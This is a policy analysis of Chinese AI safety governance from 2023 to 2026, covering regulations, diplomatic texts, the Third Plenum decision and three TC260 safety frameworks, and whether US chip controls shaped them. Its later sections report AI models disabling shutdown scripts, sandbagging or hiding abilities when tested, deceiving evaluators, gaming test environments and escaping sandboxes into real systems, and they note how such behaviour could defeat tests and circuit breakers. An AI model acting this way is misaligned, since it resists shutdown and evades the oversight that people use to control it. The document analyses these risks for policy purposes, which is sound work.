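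A small addition to the final text does look like a reaction to the controls. In the draft, the CAC encouraged companies to use *anquan* and trustworthy software, tools, computing and data. In the final version, it added chips to the front of that list and to the technologies in which it wanted independent innovation. The spiral model predicts this shift in the meaning of *anquan* towards secure supplies, though the article containing these changes imposes no duties.

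Neither version mentions loss of control or AI-aided weapons, so the softening is not evidence that officials cared less about catastrophic risk. But the exemption for research does matter for that risk, because a very capable model could be dangerous before its release, for instance if someone stole it or if it acted against its developers' wishes during testing. The CAC gave up a possible way to supervise such a model when it limited the rules to public services.

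### China's statement at the UN Security Council

On 18 July 2023, five days after the CAC issued the softened rules, China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, spoke at a Security Council meeting on AI that Britain had called. He addressed loss of control far more directly than any Chinese official text had before October 2022. According to the Council's official record, he said that the effects of AI might exceed "human cognitive boundaries" and that people must stop the technology from running away "like a wild horse". He said countries should ensure that "risks beyond human control do not occur", and people must be able to "press the pause button at critical moments". The Chinese mission's own English text, *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI* (Zhang, 2023), has "stop button" instead.

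The ambassador also warned of misuse by terrorists, called for testing throughout an AI system's life, and said that leading technology companies should avoid developing risky technologies that could have serious consequences. The passage on control is partly about weapons, since the same sentence rules out "autonomous machine killing", but its images of a pause button and a runaway horse describe a wider problem than military robots.

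Later in the speech Zhang accused rich countries of seeking "technological hegemony", building "exclusive small clubs" and obstructing the technological development of others. The UN record has "certain developed countries", while the mission's version has "a certain developed country", which more plainly points to the United States. The South China Morning Post made the accusation its main story. Zhang connected the accusation to AI safety only loosely. He did not call warnings about AI an American trick, contrary to what the spiral model would predict, and he did not make cooperation on safety conditional on access to chips.

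The speech bound no one in China, and Zhang delivered it to foreigners days after regulators at home had relaxed their rules, so a sceptic could call it diplomacy. But the relaxation contradicts the speech less than it seems to, because the domestic rules covered chatbots' output to the public and had never covered the dangers Zhang described.

### What the Global AI Governance Initiative contains

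On 18 October 2023 Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at the third Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, a summit for countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme. The initiative has eleven proposals, and its official English text is the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023).

The initiative's main safety proposal is "a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels", with AI managed differently by tier and category. Under the initiative, developers should make their systems more explainable and predictable, ensure that AI "always remains under human control", and build technology that others can review, monitor and trace. Western safety researchers would recognise these aims, but the initiative does not define the risk levels, name a danger that would put a system in the highest one, or specify who would do the testing and what would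 happen if a system failed.

The initiative calls on countries to work together against the misuse of AI by "terrorists, extreme forces, and transnational organized criminal groups". It does not mention biological or chemical weapons. The heading of the *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023), which conveyed the initiative to the UN Secretary-General, lists the biological weapons treaty and cybercrime among the related agenda items. This may reflect a broader view of the dangers than the initiative contains, but a list of agenda items is weak evidence. The initiative also opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries' "social systems and social order", which extends the party's concern with political content to foreign policy.

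In a proposal about equal rights to develop AI, China opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold other countries back. It also opposes creating barriers and disrupting supply chains through technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures", the usual diplomatic term for sanctions that one country imposes without UN approval. In an AI supply chain, the most obvious example is the American chip controls. China also asks countries in the same proposal to share AI knowledge and make the technology available as open source. The ministry did not explain how to reconcile this with keeping AI away from terrorists, who can also download open-source software.

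### Whether the initiative answered the October 2023 rule

Xi announced the initiative only hours after BIS tightened the chip controls on 17 October. He spoke on the morning of the 18th in Beijing, when it was still the evening of the 17th in Washington. The initiative is very unlikely to have been a reply to the tighter controls. The forum opened on 17 October, and a government cannot arrange a summit of foreign leaders, or clear an eleven-point programme for its head of state to announce, in a few hours.

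Officials could in theory have inserted the clause on coercive measures overnight. The Foreign Ministry dated its English text 20 October, which would have left them more time, but SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, links to a copy on the CAC's website with 18 October in its address.

The wording is also mostly older than the October 2023 rule, as a comparison with the two earlier diplomatic texts shows.

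| Subject | Ethics paper, November 2022 | UN statement, July 2023 | Initiative, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | AI "always under the control of humans" | No "risks beyond human control"; a pause button | AI "always remains under human control" |
| Oversight | "Tiered and categorized management" | Testing throughout a system's life | "Tiered and category-based management", with testing by risk level |
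| Malicious use | A general ban on unlawful uses | Terrorists and extremists | Terrorists, "extreme forces" and organised crime |
| Blocs | "Exclusive groups" | "Exclusive small clubs" | "Exclusive groups" |
| Technology restrictions | "Malicious obstruction" of other countries' development | Obstruction and "technological barriers" | Barriers, monopolies, supply-chain disruption and "unilateral coercive measures" |
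| International rules | An international agreement on AI ethics | A central coordinating role for the UN | Talks on a UN institution to govern AI |

Some of the initiative's ideas appeared in earlier Chinese documents. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs warned of "unforeseeable security challenges" from AI in its *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), and the initiative opens with a similar warning of "unpredictable risks". Zhang told the Security Council that a Chinese concept paper of February 2023 had proposed a governance framework and standards based on broad consensus. The initiative repeats this proposal, which the Chinese text introduces with "we reiterate" (我们重申) and the English text with "we call on". The ministry's list of its positions, *Artificial Intelligence Issues*, puts both the ethics paper and the initiative under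 its arms control department. If the same officials worked on both, that would explain why they share so much language.

The ministry's remarks on the day are further evidence that the clause on coercive measures was not a direct reply to Washington. In China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), a spokesperson summarised the document without mentioning chips, the United States or coercive measures, but kept its objection to exclusive groups. If officials had added the clause to answer Washington, they could easily have drawn attention to it here.

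The references to supply chains and coercive measures are the main new elements in the complaint, and they probably respond to the American chip controls that had been in place for a year. Chinese officials may also have written them in expectation of tighter controls. The reaction appears only in part of one of the eleven proposals. The passages on testing and human control have Chinese predecessors, and nothing in their history suggests that the controls made them stronger or weaker.

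### China at Bletchley Park

Two weeks after the new chip rule, China joined the United States and 27 other parties, including the European Union, in signing the Bletchley Declaration, a much more explicit statement about catastrophic risk. They signed it at the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology who, according to Sheehan, had been an AI researcher at a leading university.

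The signatories agreed that the most capable AI models could cause serious and even catastrophic harm, either through deliberate misuse or because people failed to keep the models in line with human intentions. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. No Chinese text from the preceding year had been so specific. The ethics paper and the initiative mention neither biotechnology nor catastrophe, and Zhang's remarks at the UN about losing control of AI did not explain how that might happen.

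A signature on a joint text is weaker evidence than a sentence Chinese officials wrote themselves. Sheehan points out that the declaration placed no new requirements on its signatories, and that Beijing also had reason to take part because Chinese officials often worry about being shut out of international rule-making. This worry matches the complaints about exclusive groups in all three diplomatic texts, and Britain's invitation gave China a chance to avoid exclusion.

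China's decision to sign nevertheless counts against the simplest form of the spiral model, in which tighter controls quickly make Beijing less willing to discuss catastrophic risk. It also fits the deterrence model, although Washington had not offered to relax the controls in return. Beijing may have decided to attend before BIS announced the rule, in which case the signature shows only that the rule did not change its mind.

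China kept its own programme separate from the declaration. A week after the summit, Chinese diplomats called their country "an advanced AI power" in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *We will work with global community on AI*, and said it was time to "outline our own vision", with strict risk controls and fair governance. In China, TC260 held a standards conference from 1 to 4 November, overlapping with the summit. SESEC reports that Gao Lin, head of the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, proposed there that China use Xi's initiative as the guiding framework for its standards.

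## The Third Plenum decision of July 2024

Nine months after the October 2023 chip rule, the party put AI safety into one of its most authoritative domestic documents. The Central Committee, a body of about 200 senior officials, met from 15 to 18 July 2024 for the third plenary session of its five-year term. Third plenums have had special standing since 1978, when one began the market reforms known as "Reform and Opening Up". The 2024 session produced a decision (决定), called a "resolution" in the official English translation. According to Bit Wise's *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*, it is 50 pages long and contains 300 reform measures.

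Most of the measures are abstract, and an Australian analysis, The National Interest's *Steady as Xi goes?* (2024), found little new policy in them, but officials still have to act on them. The CPC Central Committee's *Resolution of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2024) makes party committees at every level responsible for carrying out its decisions, with "full compliance with its orders and prohibitions". All the tasks are due by 2029. Party committees exist inside ministries, state companies and universities, and the one at the Beijing Institute of Technology (2024) made the decision the theme of its staff's ethics study for August.

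A ministry can also cite a clause in a decision when it asks for money, staff or new powers. The clause on AI safety does not name a responsible body, and, according to Sheehan, several parts of the state were already competing to lead on AI governance. Each therefore had a reason to claim the task.

### The wording and position of the clause

The instruction, 建立人工智能安全监管制度, takes up 12 characters in a document of about 22,000. The party's English version is "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan translates it more literally as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system". The difference matters a little because *jianguan* (监管) is the ordinary Chinese word for what a regulator does, and "oversight" sounds weaker.

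| Subject | Part of the decision | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety (item 51) | National security, under public security | Set up a system of supervision and regulation |
| Generative AI (item 40) | Culture, under the governance of cyberspace | Improve the mechanisms for developing and managing it |
| Supply chains (item 12) | Economic development | Make key supply chains self-supporting, with chips first on the list |
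| Core technologies (item 14) | Innovation | Organise a joint push for breakthroughs |
| Foreign sanctions (item 53) | National security, under foreign affairs | Strengthen the means of countering sanctions and "long-arm jurisdiction" |

Bit Wise counts only two other mentions of AI, one as an industry to promote and one as a field for cooperation with Belt and Road countries.

Item 51 covers emergencies and disaster relief, then workplace accidents, food and drugs, biological hazards, and finally cybersecurity and AI, which share its last sentence. It uses *anquan* (安全) throughout, which the party's translators rendered as "safety" for food, drugs and AI, "security" for networks, and both ("biosafety and biosecurity") for biological hazards. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), a yearly review by a Beijing-based organisation, notes that translators of some earlier documents had used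 "security" for AI. The change in translation is weak evidence of what the drafters meant.

The State Council had already used the key phrase, *anquan jianguan*, in its 2017 plan for AI. By repeating it in a Central Committee decision, the party gave an existing task a higher rank.

### Two readings of the clause

Sheehan's first reaction, quoted in Bit Wise, was that the decision showed more clearly than any earlier text that worries about AI safety had reached the top of the party. In his article that August, he pointed out that the clause is listed alongside threats to many people at once, such as natural disasters and biological hazards, while AI-generated content has its own clause in the part on culture. He concluded that the party had large-scale dangers to the public in mind and intended to act on them, though he was less sure which dangers these were. The China Media Project's *Responding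 to AI Risks* (2024) also took the decision as proof that AI safety had moved rapidly up the party's agenda, although the same group later warned against reading Western concerns into *anquan*.

Sheehan sees the influence of Chinese scientists behind the change. In October 2023 Andrew Yao, perhaps the country's most respected computer scientist, co-wrote a paper warning that unchecked AI could cause mass deaths or human extinction. Another co-author was Xue Lan, chair of the expert committee that had called for human control of AI in 2021. At the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai, shortly before the plenum, Yao and the director of the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab urged shifting research towards safety. Gao Wen, who had lectured the Politburo on AI in 2018, described human-level AI as a distant prospect. The scientists' warnings came before the clause, which fits Sheehan's account, but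 there is no public record of who persuaded the drafters.

Other observers saw the party's older concerns in the decision. *WSJ Odd Lots Podcast Third Plenum on GenAI* (2024), a post on the technology blog Interconnected, treats the placement of the generative AI clause in the part on culture as evidence that Beijing regards chatbots as a threat to its control of public discussion. That is a fair reading of item 40, but the post does not discuss item 51.

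Item 51 itself can be read in the older sense mainly because it belongs to the part on national security. Its last sentence also joins AI to cybersecurity, much as the National Security Commission had grouped AI with networks and data in May 2023. Zhang and Li (2025), two researchers at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, later proposed ways to build the system in *Establishing an Artificial Intelligence Security Regulator System in China*. Their English title uses "security", and they also present regulation as a way to remove institutional obstacles to growth. The European Values Center's *China Cyberspace Powered by AI* goes furthest, with the general claim that "AI safety" in China means the security of the regime and not the protection of users.

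Sheehan's argument from the clause's position in the decision works well against the claim that the clause is about content, since the drafters dealt with content elsewhere. It is weaker evidence of concern about catastrophe, because item 51 covers spoiled food and factory accidents as well as epidemics. A regulator could satisfy the item by treating AI as an ordinary product that sometimes injures people.

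### The party's own explanation

The party publishes study guides to teach officials how to understand a decision. CSIS, a Washington think tank, has partially translated one such guide as *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution*. The guide comes from two party publishing houses, one belonging to the Propaganda Department and the other to the Organization Department, which manages officials' careers. Question 97 is about why China needs to regulate AI *anquan*, which the translators render as "safety" in the question and "security" in most of the answer.

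The compilers warned that AI may change employment, strain law and social ethics, invade privacy and challenge the norms of international relations, with consequences for economic security and social stability. They copied this list almost word for word from the State Council's 2017 plan. They added that large models and generative AI had brought a breakthrough, but their description of the dangers predates both ChatGPT and the chip controls.

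Other parts of the answer go beyond the 2017 list. The compilers tell officials to learn from past cases of "development first, governance later" and to stop pursuing growth "at the expense of safety". They want regulators to check each "disruptive innovation" for loopholes and blind spots, and they warn of security risks that are hard to predict. An official who took this advice seriously could justify slowing down a product whose dangers nobody yet understood.

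The guide does not name loss of control or mention AI-aided weapons or catastrophe. It repeats Xi's ambiguous formula that AI must be "safe, reliable, and controllable". It cites Britain's 2023 summit, where China signed a declaration on catastrophic harm, only as an example of other countries' interest in regulation. Its summary of Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative leaves out the initiative's sentence on human control.

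The compilers place AI within Xi's doctrine of national security, which gives the security reading some support. They do not mention political content, so the guide offers little evidence that the clause was about censorship. Sheehan found a more explicit statement in the *People's Daily*, the Central Committee's newspaper, where an opinion article called for research into "frontier safety technology" and for general-purpose large models to be safe and controllable.

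An opinion article has less authority than material the party issues to train its officials. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI notes in the talk *AI Policy in China* that Xi and other members of the Politburo Standing Committee co-edited official study materials on the decision. The evidence therefore supports a modest version of Sheehan's view, that the leadership had decided AI was a public hazard that needed regulation but had not told its officials that AI might escape human control.

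### The six months after the plenum

On 12 August Zhuang Rongwen, the head of the CAC, told Xinhua how China would carry out the decision online. In the summary of the interview in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*, Zhuang first lists strengthening home-grown models and computing power, then using AI in industry, and then maintaining the "bottom lines" of *anquan*, partly through new standards.

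The state moved fastest on standards. In September 2024, TC260 published its first AI Safety Governance Framework, which included loss of control among the risks it listed. According to Concordia AI, the committee followed in January 2025 with a draft list of standards it might develop, including some on loss of control and on the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. A state body had thus connected AI *anquan* to catastrophic risk, though neither document bound any company.

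Legislation moved more slowly. In May 2024 the State Council had described an AI law as "under preparation". In July an official of the legislature indicated a preference for using existing rules flexibly and passing smaller laws where necessary. In January 2025 the party's yearly conference on law enforcement and legislation called for laws to fill gaps in several fields, including AI, but no draft of an AI law had appeared by then.

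The compulsory checks on AI continued to focus mainly on content. Concordia AI counts 302 generative AI services registered with the government since the 2023 rules, 238 of them in 2024. Developers had to run the required test questions and give regulators access to each model before launch, and both provincial and national authorities had to approve it. China thus already had a procedure for examining models before release and could have added tests for dangerous capabilities.

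According to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a review from October 2024, an early draft of the standards committee TC260's technical document for AI safety tests mentioned "long-term risks", including deception by AI systems and help with making biological weapons. When the committee began turning the document into a more authoritative national standard in May 2024, its first draft left those risks out. The plenum met two months later and had not led to a new binding rule on them by January 2025.

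China also did not create a government AI safety institute like those Britain and the United States had founded in 2023 to test advanced models. In August 2024 Sheehan reported rumours that the government was seriously considering one, but added that a new body would require a lot of bargaining between ministries. The October review found no such institute but identified existing organisations that did similar work, including TC260, the Shanghai AI Lab and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the industry ministry's think tank. Shanghai's city government set up an AI safety lab in July and Beijing's did so in September, but by January Concordia AI had seen no further news of the Shanghai lab. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* reports that in February 2025 leading Chinese institutions launched an association that they presented as China's counterpart to a safety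 institute.

The lack of an institute does not prove Beijing was indifferent, since officials had until 2029 to carry out the decision and could use bodies they already had. But an institute would have given the task a clear owner and a budget. The slow start also fits Singer and Sheehan's account, which places 2024 in a "catch-up era" of looser control.

### Safety beside self-reliance

The party gave technological self-reliance far more space than AI safety, which received half a sentence. Item 14, on reforming science and technology, is the longest of the decision's 60 tasks, according to the Jamestown Foundation, an American research group. It sets out a detailed programme covering laboratories, research funding, taxes and state purchasing. In his explanation of the decision, which Bit Wise quotes, Xi complained that China still relied too heavily on core technologies that others controlled.

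The study guide links this effort directly to American pressure. Under question 22, on supply chains, the compilers accuse the United States and other Western countries of "containment and suppression" and of forcibly cutting economic ties with China. They define a secure supply chain partly as one that keeps working under a blockade, and they put chips first among the supply chains China must control itself. They begin with China's own weakness, a manufacturing sector that was "big but not strong", and present Western pressure as making the work more urgent rather than as the origin of the policy.

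In question 22, *anquan* means secure supplies, the sense the spiral model predicts the word will drift towards under pressure. In the decision, however, the party still used both senses, applying *anquan* to supply chains in item 12 and to public hazards in item 51, and it gave AI a new place among the hazards while the chip controls were in force. That counts against the simplest spiral prediction, in which pressure crowds out safety language. It does not rule out a weaker effect, because the controls may have helped direct most of the officials' attention and money to self-reliance.

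The guide's answer on AI safety refers to American policy twice, both times in a passage on global governance. The compilers first cite American AI safety standards, ahead of European and British measures, as a reason China needs a system of its own. At the end of the passage, they oppose *xiaoyuan gaoqiang* (小院高墙) in AI, but they do not give this as a reason for regulating AI. CSIS translates the phrase as "walled gardens", but it is the Chinese version of "small yard, high fence", the Biden administration's description of its own technology controls. If Washington influenced the clause, American AI regulation may have mattered more than the chip restrictions.

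## The three TC260 safety frameworks, 2024 to 2026

The fullest official Chinese account of AI risks is the AI Safety Governance Framework, published by TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee under the CAC. The first version came out on 9 September 2024, less than two months after the Third Plenum, followed by version 2.0 on 15 September 2025 and version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. Changes between versions are easier to interpret than differences between a speech and a regulation, because the same committee revised the same document each time. The English text grew from fewer than 30 pages in 2024 to about 80 in 2026.

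### Who wrote them and what force they have

All three versions carry TC260's name, but the organisations that drafted them changed. *New AI safety governance framework unveiled* (Jiang, 2025) reports that the national computer emergency response centre, CNCERT/CC, developed the 2025 text with AI institutes and companies. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) notes that the framework's acknowledgments include Alibaba and Huawei, as well as universities, research laboratories and technical bodies close to the government. The official announcement of the 2026 version, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (新华网, 2026), lists the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technical support centre first among the drafters. The frameworks therefore record what a broad group of specialists could agree on under the regulator's guidance. This makes them stronger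 evidence of official thinking than a think-tank report, but weaker than a decision by the party leadership.

None of the versions is binding. Sheehan and Singer compare the 2025 text to the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards agency, but expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster. In an interview with the state broadcaster (央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026)), Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, called version 3.0 a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies. A company that ignores the framework may therefore have a harder time with its regulator.

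| Subject | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | The last of 26 listed risks | A sudden "leap" in intelligence; a new principle of preventing loss of control | AI that improves itself; models that deceive their testers |
| Weapons | AI lowers the skill needed to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons | Extremists could retrieve weapons knowledge through AI | A call for agreed rules on catastrophic risks |
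| Open-weight models | Flaws may spread through reuse; open source is also a remedy for supply problems | Criminals could train "malicious models" | Users may remove safeguards, and developers cannot repair every copy |
| Agents | No mention | Part of the background to the revision | A risk class and a long appendix of their own |
| Grading | By system, with registration of the most powerful | By risk, on five levels | The same three grading factors as in 2.0 |
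| Countermeasures to loss of control | Emergency controls in key sectors | Circuit breakers and "one-click control" | Monitoring, early warning and emergency response |

### How the warning about loss of control changed

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists loss of control last among its risks, under "ethical risks", after discrimination and the disruption of the traditional social order. It describes an AI that obtains outside resources on its own, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and tries to take control from humans. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the framework says only that this could not be ruled out. The official English version is a little stronger, saying "there is a risk".

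The first framework had only one sentence on loss of control, so Concordia AI was generous to credit it with a "substantial treatment" of the risks from frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. But that sentence described the steps by which people might lose control, which China's UN ambassador had not done when he spoke of a runaway horse and a pause button in 2023.

The 2024 framework contains few measures against loss of control. At the end, it lists technical countermeasures for each risk, and the only provision it cites for loss of control calls for efficient emergency controls on AI systems in government departments, critical infrastructure and other areas that affect public safety. Elsewhere, it calls for users in these sectors to keep AI products under human authorisation and control. Both measures apply where an AI system is in use, and neither would stop a developer from building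 a system that could copy itself.

The second framework, published a year later, described a faster version of this scenario. According to The Straits Times, it warned that AI might make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence before acquiring resources, copying itself and seeking power. A sudden leap would leave people less time to notice and respond than a slow loss of control. The framework also added a fifth principle to the original four, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". A commentary on the CAC's website described this principle as a guard against risks to human survival and development, and mentioned a scenario of AI "breaking loose".

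Version 2.0 also covered remedies in more detail. Sheehan and Singer report that it proposed circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Its new appendix on trustworthy AI began with a call for a system of human control at critical stages, so that "humans retain the final decision-making authority".

Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered the extreme risks one of the most important updates in version 2.0. In a Chinese commentary that Sheehan and Singer quote, he wrote that the framework had brought existential risks into policy considerations, such as AI-made weapons of mass destruction and uncontrollable AI behaviour. Both examples were already in version 1.0, so Hong exaggerates the novelty. But version 2.0 did move preventing loss of control from the bottom of a list to the governing principles. Sheehan and Singer treat such commentaries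 as useful but imperfect guides to how officials will apply the text.

The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says that AI has already shown a "self-accelerating" trend (自加速态势), in which models learn and optimise on their own and recursively improve themselves. TC260 had previously treated this part of the danger as hypothetical. The preface calls for close attention to whether the speed and direction of the technology will outrun human foresight and control. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) highlights the same passage, although the summary of the column says only that AI "may" show this trend.

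Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then build better ones still. Many Western researchers who expect a rapid loss of control expect it to come from this process, which could cause the kind of leap that the 2025 drafters feared. Gao Wen and his co-authors warned of it in 2021, but they were influential scientists giving their own opinion. In 2026 a committee under the CAC described the process as under way. In the preface, the committee calls only for attention and vigilance and does not suggest slowing down.

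The framework still uses the term "loss of control" (*shikong*, 失控) loosely. In version 3.0, the principle of preventing it begins with out-of-control behaviour by agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. That would cover both an agent that deletes the wrong files and one that seeks power over people. Version 2.0 applies the term to knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons spreading to the wrong people. Counting the term across the three versions would mix these dangers together. The descriptions of what the AI does are better evidence, and by 2026 they had become much more specific.

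### A model that breaks out of its test

One of the most specific descriptions in version 3.0 is of a model escaping from its developers' test environment. The framework classifies this under the safety risks of models themselves, as "behaviour deviating from expectations" (行为偏离预期). It says that a model pursuing a goal may take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation and get round its safeguards. The model may even deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse users' instructions.

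They support this with three examples from what they call industry reports. Some models responded to a shutdown order by rewriting or disabling the shutdown script and continuing the task. Others recognised that they were being tested, then deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done. A third group exploited flaws in the test environment to raise their scores, broke out of isolation and intruded into real systems.

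TC260 named no companies, but the last example resembles an incident in July 2026, when escaped OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Straits Times reports that in August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got past the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. If the drafters had these cases in mind, they were learning about loss of control partly from foreign tests and accidents, a form of Western influence very different from pressure through export controls.

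In 2024, version 1.0 put loss of control among the ethical risks of using AI, but version 3.0 lists this behaviour among the risks inherent in the technology, alongside made-up answers and malicious inputs. This classification implies that a model can become dangerous through flaws in its own design, even without a malicious user. Version 3.0 still mentions AI escaping human control altogether as a possible wider effect on society.

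If the escaped model is an agent and attacks another computer, the event also falls under the framework's cybersecurity risks. The framework describes an agent that has a legitimate task but breaks the rules and independently forms an intention to attack. It warns that, in serious cases, this could cause large cybersecurity incidents without warning. It attributes the danger to weak limits on the model's behaviour, poor isolation and inadequate real-time monitoring.

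To counter these weaknesses, the principle on loss of control calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described the testing in 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). A company assesses its own system, an outside body verifies the result, and regulators review it and make spot checks. The tests should change as the technology does and continue through the whole process.

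But a model that hides its abilities could pass all three stages of testing, and one that disables a shutdown script might also defeat a circuit breaker. The drafters acknowledge that such behaviour challenges both the validity of safety tests and people's ability to control and interrupt AI. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technical support centre, admitted in the same CCTV report that China still lacked regular professional testing of models' safety guardrails, so the countermeasure is partly a plan for future testing.

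The last step is grading, which decides how strict the measures should be. Version 3.0 grades risks by where people use the system, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is. An advanced agent that helps run power grids across the country would rank high on all three factors, while an equally advanced model in a laboratory would rank high only on intelligence, since few people use it and it runs nothing important. The factors go back to version 2.0, which had five risk levels, from low to "extremely serious", according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*.

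Two of the three grading factors measure how people use a system and reveal little about what it could do before release. This makes them poorly suited to assessing the risk of escape, because the model in TC260's own example escaped during a test. Regulators can still put a laboratory model in a high grade if they give enough weight to the third factor, intelligence. Otherwise the grading will have the same gap as the CAC's 2023 rules on generative AI, which exempted research that did not provide services to the public.

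Version 1.0 had a proposal that would fit such a model better. It called for the state to register AI systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities" passed an unspecified threshold, and to require safety protection throughout their life cycle, including research and testing.

### Weapons, open models and agents

Version 1.0 is clearer about weapons than about loss of control. It warns that AI could greatly reduce the skill that non-experts need to design, make, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. The same item mentions cyberweapons that find and exploit software flaws automatically. BIS gave much the same warning three months later, in December, to justify its third round of chip controls on China.

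TC260 was less willing to include the risk of weapons in a standard than in a document that companies did not have to follow. It left biological weapons out of its May 2024 draft standard for safety tests, but covered weapons in a non-binding document four months later. The committee may have thought the tests too immature for a standard, or industry may have resisted them, so the earlier omission does not show that the committee was unaware of the risk.

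Version 2.0, from 2025, explains more than version 1.0 about how the danger might arise. According to Sheehan and Singer, it warns that extremists and terrorists might obtain weapons knowledge through AI systems that retrieve outside documents as they answer. Sheehan and Singer consider this perhaps the most detailed official Chinese admission that training a modern model inevitably includes knowledge with both civilian and military uses. The remedy they quote, keeping sensitive weapons data out of training, appeared in version 1.0 in almost the same words, and it would do little about documents that a model retrieves after training.

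Version 3.0 calls in its general principles for active research into agreed rules for AI's "catastrophic risks" (灾难性风险), a term that does not appear in the English text of version 1.0. The corresponding paragraph in 2024 included a commitment to safeguard "national sovereignty, security and development interests", which version 3.0 omits there. National security still appears a few lines later, but now alongside "human survival and development" in a list of things that AI must not endanger. These changes shift the framework's emphasis somewhat toward dangers that all countries share.

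Open-weight models are a harder subject for Chinese officials because anyone can download and modify them, and China's leading AI companies have released many. The 2024 framework treated openness mostly as a benefit. It recommended open-source technology to make supply chains more secure, and the only risk it listed from openness was that flaws in one model would pass to others built on it.

Sheehan and Singer judge that Version 2.0 contained the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. It warned that open models would make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models", and its countermeasure was to assess more carefully how flaws spread. Sheehan and Singer find this unsatisfying, as it does nothing to stop criminals who want a model to be harmful.

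The 2026 framework identifies the main difficulty with open models, which is that users can remove or weaken the safeguards and the developer cannot update or repair every copy. Before this, it gives a longer list of complaints that the makers of closed models set the safety rules alone, keep them opaque and make outside audits difficult. The best American models are closed, so the comparison favors Chinese industry, but both sets of complaints are reasonable, and experts in Europe and the United States make them too.

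Agents account for most of the new material in version 3.0. The word "agent" does not appear in the 2024 text, and Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* lists the arrival of agents among the reasons for the 2025 revision. Version 3.0 gives agents their own class of risks, which covers stolen identities, excessive permissions, faulty planning, compromised tools and corrupted memory. An appendix on managing these risks is longer than the other two appendices combined. In the television interview, which China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) excerpts in English, Wen said agents mark a structural shift because what they do online now has effects in the physical world.

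The order of the risks also changed. Version 1.0 listed harmful or false content, including threats to "ideological security", as the first risk from using AI. Version 3.0 begins the same section with agents, robots and cyberattacks. This suggests that the committee is concerned with more than content, though order is only a weak sign of priority. Sheehan and Singer expect political content to remain the main concern of binding rules.

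### Development remains the first priority

The frameworks kept their commitment to growth even as they gave more attention to catastrophic risk. The 2024 text includes a commitment to give equal emphasis to development and security and, in the next line, one to "prioritize the innovative development of AI". The 2026 text repeats both commitments and calls innovation the "first priority" (第一要务). It also keeps the statement that preventing risks is the framework's starting point and final goal. These commitments cannot all be met if read literally, but officials on either side of an argument can quote the document.

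Version 3.0 gives companies more room to experiment by recommending "sandbox" regulation, in which they try out new technology under supervision and with some tolerance for mistakes. (This is different from the sandbox that isolates a model during a test.) Li told CCTV that this would give innovators room to make and correct errors. The approach suits products whose failures are small and reversible, but it is harder to reconcile with the same document's concern about attacks that come without warning.

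Sheehan and Singer concluded in 2025 that Beijing gave development more weight than risk in both rhetoric and practice, but thought detailed work on risks and countermeasures might be giving substance to safety language that had been mostly symbolic. A speaker in *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a May 2026 discussion from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, took a similar view. The speaker cited version 2.0 as evidence that AI safety had risen much higher on the government's agenda, but said officials had not yet decided what they thought of it.

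### Chips and the United States

The framework has included a complaint about chip controls since version 1.0, which lists supply-chain security among the risks inherent in AI. It warns that "certain countries" might use export restrictions and other unilateral coercive measures to hold back development and disrupt the global supply chain, which could cut off chips, software and tools. The Foreign Ministry had made almost the same complaint in the Global AI Governance Initiative, but the framework includes it in a list of technical hazards.

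Under the spiral model, this meaning of *anquan* (安全) should grow under pressure, yet the clause hardly changed over the next two years. Version 3.0 again accuses certain countries, without naming the United States, of using technological monopolies and export controls to obstruct development. It adds services to the list of what could be cut off, which may refer to rented computing power or access to American models. The English text of version 1.0 says these countries "may" act this way, while the Chinese text of version 3.0 states it as fact, but the difference could easily come from the translation.

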